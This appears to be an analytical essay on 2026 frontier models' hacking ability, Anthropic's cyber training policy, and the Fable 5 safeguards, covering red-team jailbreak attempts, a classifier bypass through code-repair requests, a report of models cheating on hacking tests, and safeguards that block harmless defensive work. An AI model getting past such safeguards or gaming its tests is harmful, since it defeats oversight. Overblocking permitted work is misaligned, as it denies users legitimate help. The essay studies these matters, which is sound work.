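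Comparing different models from the same period avoids that problem, and the link then looks weaker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plotted models' general ability against their scores on autonomous attacks and found no simple linear relationship. Several of the most capable models did not have the highest attack scores. According to the report, planning over many stages mattered more than top scores in knowledge or coding. Closed models also seemed more inclined to carry out attacks than open ones, so the attack scores reflect willingness as well as ability.

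A model built for code can also be unremarkable at hacking. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that strong coding models may be able to automate attacks, but finds that Code World Model was no better at hacking than other open models. Its testers thought safety training might have affected some of the results.

GPT-5.3-Codex is another kind of counterexample. It did about as well as its predecessors on OpenAI's test of reproducing changes that programmers had made to a large codebase, but it scored 80% on simulated network attacks, up from 53%. SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI had trained it to identify software vulnerabilities. At least some of the rise in OpenAI's models' hacking ability may therefore have come from deliberate training, which a developer could choose to leave out.

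Other confounding factors affect all these comparisons:

- **Overlapping tests.** The Frontier Model Forum lists a version of SWE-bench as a cyber benchmark. Anyone who uses it to measure both abilities will find that they rise together.
- **Spending.** On AISI's simulated networks, models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A newer model may score higher partly because its testers let it work for longer.
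- **Cheating.** *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that models inflate their scores on hacking tests by taking shortcuts such as looking up published solutions. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so this mostly makes the scores less reliable.

The failures of gpt-oss are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation than any of the correlations, because they suggest how coding ability and hacking ability might be linked. If poor time management and clumsy use of tools were what limited hacking in 2025, training that fixed these problems for programmers would have helped attackers too. A modest gain in general reliability could also have caused a sudden jump in successful attacks, which would look like a new ability to hack. If an exploit takes ten steps and all of them have to work, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in 11% of attempts,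 while one that does so 95% of the time will succeed in 60%.

This evidence supports a link between hacking ability and general skill at long tasks, which coding agents need, but it doesn't show how much specialised security training adds. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same programming work and give security exercises to only one of them, which none of these studies did.

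## April to July 2026: models released without cyber training

The closest public example of such a comparison is three models that Anthropic released between April and July 2026. Anthropic tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, then avoided training Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It has not published an otherwise identical counterpart to any of the three that did get security training. But it ran them on many of the same hacking tests as its Mythos models, with the outer safeguards off, so the scores are a reasonable guide to what the models can do.

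### Trying to reduce hacking ability in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after it announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview. In the release announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that it had experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This means reducing them more than other capabilities, ideally without affecting the others at all. The phrase could cover methods ranging from leaving security exercises out of training to unlearning.

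In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the journalist Bathgate could not remember another developer trying to limit the capabilities of one of its own leading models. He thought that if the attempt worked, the Opus family could split into models that specialise in some tasks and fall behind on others.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the AI blogger thezvi, summarised the model's system card as showing greater overall capabilities than Opus 4.6 but similar cyber ability. A successful differential reduction would produce this pattern, with coding ability rising while hacking ability stays level.

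Anthropic's efforts to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability could have failed and still produced these results. Opus 4.7 came out only about two months after Opus 4.6, and hacking ability might not have changed much in that time even without those efforts. Opus 4.6 was also already poor at writing exploits. It turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Opus 4.7 did so 3 times in 250. Both scores are so close to zero that the test can't detect a reduction. To know whether the efforts had any effect, Anthropic would need to test a version of Opus 4.7 trained without them, and it has not published results for one.

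### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. The cybersecurity section of its system card doesn't mention any policy on cyber training, but in July Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* stated that the company had intentionally avoided training either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

In much of post-training today, a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training reinforces whatever led to success. Hacking exercises suit this method well because a program can easily check whether the model retrieved a hidden token. A developer who leaves these exercises out never directly rewards the model for breaking into anything.

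Leaving out cyber training removes much less than data filtering would. Pretraining data can still include text about security, and the model still learns to read unfamiliar code, run programs and trace the causes of crashes, all of which an attacker has to do. It is also unclear what counts as a "cyber task", since a programmer who repairs a memory error may be fixing a vulnerability without thinking of it as security work. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says only that it did not "deliberately" train the model on cybersecurity tasks, so its ordinary coding data may have included some.

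The system card for Opus 4.8 compares it with its predecessor on several hacking tests. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model gets a description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to trigger the flaw. The Firefox test uses 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the browser. The model gets five attempts per category to turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It earns half a point for controlling a register (a small store inside the processor) and a full point for a working exploit.

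ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Google has already fixed. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and tries to build an exploit from them. It collects up to 16 "flags" for intermediate achievements, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. These are the results Anthropic published in May, with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
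|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws triggered on the first try (%) | 73.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control (%) | 35.2 | 68.8 | 86.8 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits (%) | 1.2 | 8.8 | 70.8 |
| ExploitBench, average flags (of 16) | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

Opus 4.8 improved on every row of the table, even though Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks. But on OSS-Fuzz, where the model must find a flaw itself before exploiting it, Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 roughly equal to Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest of five grades on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never scored above the middle grade.

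If Anthropic stopped its reduction efforts after Opus 4.7, some of Opus 4.8's improvement may be regained skill that those efforts had suppressed, rather than new ability. The gap between the models and Mythos Preview is small on CyberGym but very large on full Firefox exploits because most of Anthropic's recent models could already trigger a flaw but could not build a working exploit from it.

### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

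In June Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic said it was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and its system card compares the three models.

The OSS-Fuzz test resembles the crash test that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview in April. Its five grades also run from a basic crash to control of the program. The model gets a fully patched program and one of about 830 entry points across 228 projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be.

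CyScenarioBench, from the security lab Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages, each depending on the last. The target is a simulated organisation with security monitoring that responds and employees of varying caution. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's scenarios.

The last column of this table gives the share of the distance between Opus 4.8's score and Mythos 5's that Opus 5 covered:

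| Test, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success (%) | 38.5 | 79.4 | 80 | 99 |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control (of 250) | 172 | 218 | 225 | 87 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits (of 250) | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55 |
| ExploitBench, average flags (of 16) | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87 |
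| ExploitBench, full code-execution exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved (%) | 24.4 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 41 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but finished far fewer exploits. In the Firefox test, it fell behind after gaining at least partial control. From there it went on to a full exploit 60% of the time, while Mythos 5 did so 98% of the time. The OSS-Fuzz counts of 4 and 13 are too small to prove much by themselves, because two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about one time in twenty. But Opus 5 trailed in all three tests that counted complete exploits, so luck is not a good explanation for the gap.

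A fifth test, ExploitGym, has 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5's performance with a two-hour limit on each attempt. It makes no such claim for the six-hour limit, which suggests that Mythos 5 made better use of the extra time. The scoring is a little unreliable because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

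### Whether the gap comes from the missing training

A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them is close to what AI developers want to sell to programmers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported that Anthropic presented the gap between these two skills as deliberate. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 5* also attributed the gap partly to Anthropic avoiding cyber training.

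The best argument for this view is that Opus 5 kept up with other models on ordinary work. It scored higher than every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software tasks. On CursorBench, another coding test, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards added. If two models program equally well but one writes exploits much better, something other than programming skill must account for the difference, and security training is an obvious candidate.

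But that explanation only works if Mythos 5 had cyber training. In April, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its hacking abilities. If the same was true of Mythos 5, neither model had much cyber training, and the gap has to come from something else.

Opus 4.6 was also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, at least in Firefox, before Anthropic said anything about holding cyber ability back. So a model can have this gap simply because exploiting flaws is harder.

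Small differences in reliability also compound over the steps of an exploit, so Opus 5 could be only slightly less reliable than Mythos 5 at each step and still complete far fewer exploits. This doesn't explain why Opus 5 would be less reliable at exploits in particular, since it did very well on long programming tasks, which also have many steps.

Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws also rests on less evidence than it seems to. Anthropic cites OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test, but only OSS-Fuzz measures discovery. In the Firefox test, Anthropic supplies the crashes, so a partial score measures the early stages of exploitation. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos Preview scored 76.7%, Opus 5 79.4% and Mythos 5 80%. These scores may be close because the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for all three models, in which case the test would barely distinguish a stronger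 model from a weaker one.

### The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 eight weeks apart under the same policy of not training on cyber tasks. The number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, and on the Firefox test it rose from 22 to 131. A change in that policy can't be the reason, and Anthropic attributes the increase to the model becoming more generally capable.

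The results for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model from June, fit this explanation. Anthropic also attributes Sonnet 5's cyber skill to general ability rather than targeted training. The model wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench tasks. Among the models that Anthropic says it did not train for hacking, the number of full exploits on ExploitBench ranges from 0 to 99, and more capable models wrote more.

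AISI had reached a similar view by the time it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought attack ability was increasingly a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming. AISI inferred this from a trend across models, and an outside tester can't easily tell what a developer trained for. Opus 5 is better evidence because its developer has stated the policy.

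Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, but by July it also rivalled Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags on ExploitBench, against 9.90 for Mythos Preview in May, and found flaws in slightly more of the OSS-Fuzz targets. It produced full exploits less often, with 4 against 12 on OSS-Fuzz and 52% against 71% on Firefox. If the training policy limited Opus 5's cyber ability at all, it delayed this level of ability by less than four months on some of these tests.

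Anthropic used safeguards as well as the policy. Because Opus 5 was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5, the company gave it classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, which let ordinary users look for flaws in source code but block exploit writing.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and found that they performed much like Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. They completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 in its later test, but with so few attempts the difference is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

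No model has completed "Doing Life", a newer simulation with some basic defences: antivirus software on every machine, older communication protocols switched off, and cryptographic signatures on network traffic. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. It also did not complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial simulation, where it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remains the only model to have completed that simulation.

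The training policy made no clear difference on these networks. A likely reason is that the simulations contain weaknesses that real attackers often rely on, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who can chain these together may not need to write a new exploit against modern protections. Chaining them takes persistence, organisation and careful note-taking, which coding agents also need and which Anthropic was trying to improve.

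CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation because it also tests long attacks, and Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its tasks, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5. The benchmark's monitoring responds to the attacker, while AISI's simulations record detections without acting on them, so the extra difficulty may come from having to avoid a response or recover from one. The benchmark also has only nine scenarios, which is a very small sample.

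AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has gained access. The finding is limited because AISI gave the model a starting point and a goal, and the networks had no active defenders. It is still bad news for anyone who hopes to limit misuse by leaving out cyber training. This skill is more useful than a new browser exploit to a criminal who wants to rob poorly defended companies, and it is the one on which Opus 5 was hardest to tell apart from Mythos 5.

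### Other differences between the models

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Any of these could account for part of the gap with Mythos 5. Opus 5 may be a smaller model than Fable 5, since Anthropic charges half as much for it, although prices also reflect efficiency and marketing. A larger model can usually store more rare details, and an exploit for Chrome or the Linux kernel depends on many of them. The blog post on Opus 5 is also consistent with this explanation, since it describes Mythos models as having a quality that comes with size and that most tasks don't need.

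The training data could also have helped Opus 5 with hacking. Anthropic trained it partly on text and code generated by other models, but did not say which ones. If Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 wrote some of that material, Opus 5 may have learned some of their methods for analysing programs, even from examples unrelated to security. Its training data also runs to May 2026, so it could include public accounts of flaws that appear in the tests. Either possibility would mean that general progress explains less of the jump from Opus 4.8 than it appears to.

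The evidence that Opus 5 and Fable 5 are equally good at programming is flawed. In the Frontier-Bench runs, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a classifier blocked either model. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to intervene far more often, so the weaker substitute may have lowered Fable 5's score more. Opus 5 might then be somewhat behind Mythos 5 in coding as well as in hacking, and security training would explain less of the hacking gap.

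Reluctance could also partly explain why Opus 5 earned good partial scores but finished fewer exploits, if the model became less willing to continue as an exploit neared completion. Anthropic switched off the outer safeguards for these tests but did not say that it had used a helpful-only version of Opus 5. Its audit found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. There is no direct sign that reluctance affected the results, and Anthropic's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming, but testing a helpful-only version would have shown whether it did.

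The best models are also reaching the limits of the tests. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Opus 5 system card because the best models were already scoring near the maximum. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 turned all but 4 of its 225 partial successes into full exploits, so a stronger model could hardly do better at that stage. As more models approach these limits, the differences between their scores will shrink whether or not their abilities have converged.

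### What happened with Opus 5.5

Anthropic reported that its next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, restored the gap with Opus 5, substantially outperforming it on almost every cyber test, including all three that had counted full exploits. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported for the new model. In two months, the Opus models had caught up with the Mythos models at both finding flaws and writing exploits. It would be important to know whether Anthropic was still keeping cyber tasks out of training.

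Anthropic has not made clear whether the policy still applied to Opus 5.5. The Opus 5 announcement had presented that model as one without cyber training, but *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) does not present Opus 5.5 that way. It opens with the model's performance on coding and other professional work and with its safety results. In an October summary of its models, Anthropic (2026) lists public, private, user and synthetic data as the sources for Opus 5.5 and says post-training aimed to make it a good assistant, but does not mention cyber tasks. These omissions are weak evidence that the policy had ended, because the system card for Opus 4.8 had not mentioned it either.

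If Anthropic kept its policy of leaving out cyber training, Opus 5.5 is strong evidence that the policy only delays hacking ability, since general progress had closed even the gap in exploit writing. If Anthropic dropped the policy, the added training could explain much of the rise in hacking ability, and the policy might have caused part of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

In either case, Anthropic had to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse of the ability. Its rules about which cyber requests to block were the same for Opus 5.5 as for Opus 5. But because of the model's capabilities, it set the classifiers to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks, which meant more false alarms. Anthropic said this would be temporary while it worked to reduce them.

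## June and July 2026: the same model with and without cyber safeguards

Anthropic had also used a wide margin against jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5, one of two forms of a new model it released on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic says both forms have the same weights, so any difference between them in hacking comes from outside the model. They are the clearest public example of a developer changing what users can get from a model without changing its capability.

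In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer this level of ability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards. The company's rules placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers for hacking, but it chose to add the new safeguards anyway.

### How a request reaches the weaker model

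Fable 5 has the same kind of two-stage classifier check that Anthropic later used on Opus 5. If the check flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 see flagged requests blocked, with a reason, unless they turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Other new classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and work on building advanced AI.

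The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking and published no separate scores for Fable 5. Opus 4.8's own safeguards also apply to flagged requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reported that those safeguards cut Opus 4.8's success at triggering known flaws from nearly 80% to 1%.

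Those figures describe users who don't try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic also tested how often an automated attacker that did try could get short hacking tasks done. It succeeded on 5% of them with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had picked tasks that older models could usually complete, so the low figure for Fable 5 reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill. An attacker who needed only these simple tasks could have used Opus 4.8 instead. Fable 5's safeguards matter for harder tasks, and Anthropic had not yet seen anyone bypass the safeguards on those tasks.

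Anthropic also reported that over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Participants spent most of that time attacking similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, and they could not use highly automated methods. AISI made faster progress against Fable 5's own safeguards, getting answers to single questions about hacking within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get a long task completed. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to detect and fix breaches after that.

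### Blocking some harmless work on purpose

In July Anthropic published the four categories of cyber use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
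| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk category because a classifier can't categorize every request correctly. If Anthropic blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous, it would miss some dangerous ones that looked slightly safer. So it sets the classifier to trigger on requests that are probably harmless too, and calls this the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

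The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only work that Anthropic would have been content to allow. They would need a stronger jailbreak to reach exploit writing.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all users and all the subjects the classifiers monitor, so it is a poor measure of how much the safeguards disrupt security workers. If security workers accounted for 2% of sessions, for example, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

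The standard over-refusal test was even less informative. Fable 5 scored 0.01% with the classifiers running, probably because the test contains little security work and Opus 4.8 still answers the requests passed to it.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" moved a user to the weaker model, though Anthropic soon fixed that case. Security workers complained that they couldn't get Fable 5 to do basic defensive tasks. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Fable 5's sensitivity became a joke among them on launch day.

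### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government acted on the opposite complaint, that the safeguards were too weak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of them. The disputed outputs came from requests to repair faulty code.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

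At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

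More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the controls. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifier disrupts programmers' work.

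### Whether the ability can be taken away from attackers alone

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She opposed the order in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She considered the requests in the report ordinary defensive work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed, pointing out that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

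Her argument is strong as a claim about what the model knows. Repairing software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, and the experiments on removing knowledge from models give no reason to think a developer could delete one skill and keep the other.

Anthropic was trying to control who could use the ability, not to remove it from the model, and the new classifier shows that it could block the disputed requests. So Moussouris was wrong that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, if fixing it means stopping this technique. But she was right that blocking it would cause more false alarms. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says she predicted them because defenders write and debug code every day.

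How much those false alarms hurt defenders depends on the task. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could also identify the flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report, so a defender with similar code would lose little by falling back to Opus 4.8. A defender would lose more when a flaw is too subtle for Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 would also help an attacker most with such a flaw.

Moussouris also warned of unintended effects. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered the reports and samples that defenders share during an attack, and she spent years helping to renegotiate it. The episode is a good precedent for the June order, which cut off the Glasswing partners as well as possible attackers. It is less relevant to classifiers, because a developer can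 adjust those within weeks.

### Whether the safeguard had failed

The government based its case on Anthropic's promise that safeguards would keep the public from using the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had released the model only because of those safeguards, and outsiders had got past some of them within days. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. A source close to the company told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Neither side has published records of the calls that would settle the dispute.

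Part of the safeguard did fail, and Anthropic accepts that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were supposed to block. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amazon's concerns, according to people familiar with them, centred on this kind of code, known as a proof of concept. Security teams write it to understand a flaw and check repairs, but it can also help an attacker get started.

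The public evidence doesn't support Fox Business's claim that the bypass opened the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. Moussouris, who had read the report, didn't describe anything like that, and Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

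A better argument for the government is that a minor bypass can warn of worse ones. Fable 5 still has all of Mythos 5's ability in its weights, so a universal jailbreak would expose all of it. AISI's partial success before the launch suggests this worry was reasonable. But if it was the reason for the order, the remedy didn't fit, because a classifier trained against one technique does little to stop undiscovered ones. A weak public safeguard also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners and which had no cyber classifiers to bypass.

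Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed it and had not needed to. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether the government found more than Amazon did.

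### Anthropic's case against the order

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company wrote that every safeguard in the industry has such jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

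Anthropic later tested eight other models on the flaw that Fable 5 had written demonstration code for. All eight produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The signatories of the open letter also said competing models could do this work. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new.

This result is weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers used software with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If weaker models could find all of these flaws, the test was too easy to show what Fable 5 would have found in difficult code with the same kind of request. To rule out a serious bypass, Anthropic would need to try the technique on flaws that only its Mythos models can find, which its published comparisons don't do.

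Anthropic tightened the classifier even though it regarded the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work. If its assessment of the severity was right, the change prevented little harm and inconvenienced honest programmers. Anthropic most likely made the change because it needed to satisfy the government. Moussouris worried that other US developers would now make their models overly restrictive too, to avoid similar orders. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the episode had in practice created a licensing system, and an official confirmed that the administration expected to see any future Mythos-level model before release.

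The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, but it doesn't show that classifiers can safely separate a model's coding ability from its hacking ability. All sides agree that someone will probably get past the classifiers eventually.

### Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors add up scores for four things:

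- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessment starts with capability gain and ends at CJS-0 if that score is zero. This is because blocking something an attacker can easily get elsewhere prevents very little harm but still stops defenders from using it.

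Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, they would have gained a way into a huge number of computers, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it, so an attacker no longer needs the model to find it.

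If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, the outputs that Amazon reported would probably rate CJS-0 on this scale. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and its first criterion is the one on which the company had the strongest case. That is a reason to want people outside the company to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the criterion wrong. Assessors can raise a provisional rating for reasons the four scores don't cover, such as a jailbreak that reveals one critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

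A scale that rates jailbreaks against existing tools also shifts whenever a developer releases a better model. If one company makes a new ability widely available, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in another model adds less and gets a lower rating. Wallace and colleagues warned that small steps can add up to a dangerous level, and their warning applies here too.

### From the type of flaw to the type of code

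Anthropic used the same reasoning to decide which searches for flaws Fable 5 should block. It wanted to stop only "high-uplift" discovery, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. This rule is sensible in principle but hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to check a program looks the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only an expert could find, and nobody knows which until the model has checked it.

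With Opus 5, on 24 July, Anthropic based its restrictions on a distinction that a classifier can detect. Ordinary users may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but the classifiers block the same work on compiled programs (binaries), the machine instructions that customers usually receive. The classifiers still block writing exploits for both.

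Whether a request involves source code or a compiled program is a rough guide to whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. A company that wants to secure its own product has the source code, while an attacker who targets a commercial product often has only the compiled version. This distinction doesn't help with open-source software, which attackers can read as easily as defenders can. Some of the most important flaws that Mythos Preview found, including those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, were in open-source software. Restricting work on compiled programs also shuts out defenders with good reasons to examine them, such as those who want to check a supplier's product and don't have its source code.

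The new rule gave the public much more ability to find flaws than Fable 5 had when it returned three weeks earlier, because Opus 5 finds them about as often as Mythos 5 does on Anthropic's main test. After the weaker Opus 5 had made similar ability widely available, Anthropic relaxed the rule for its stronger public model too. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 has safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, except that it allows searches for flaws in source code, as Opus 5 does.

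### Checking the person instead of the request

In penetration testing and exploit writing, neither the wording of a request nor the form of the code shows whether the user has permission. Anthropic therefore verifies users and then loosens the classifiers for them. It already offered a single level of this access for its Opus and Sonnet models, and in June it advised professionals whose work Fable 5 blocked to apply for that access to Opus 4.8.

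Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the wider scheme that replaced it in October. The scheme's three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, all include Mythos 5.1. Individuals, such as independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software, can apply only for Defense Access. Red Team and Specialized Access are for organisations, and Anthropic and the US government together review every new applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models.

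Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their security work and confirm that they have the security controls their tier requires. Those controls matter because anyone who took over a verified account would get its looser classifiers. Anthropic keeps records of members' use by default to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. Members may use their access on their own code and systems, but need separate approval to do security work for customers.

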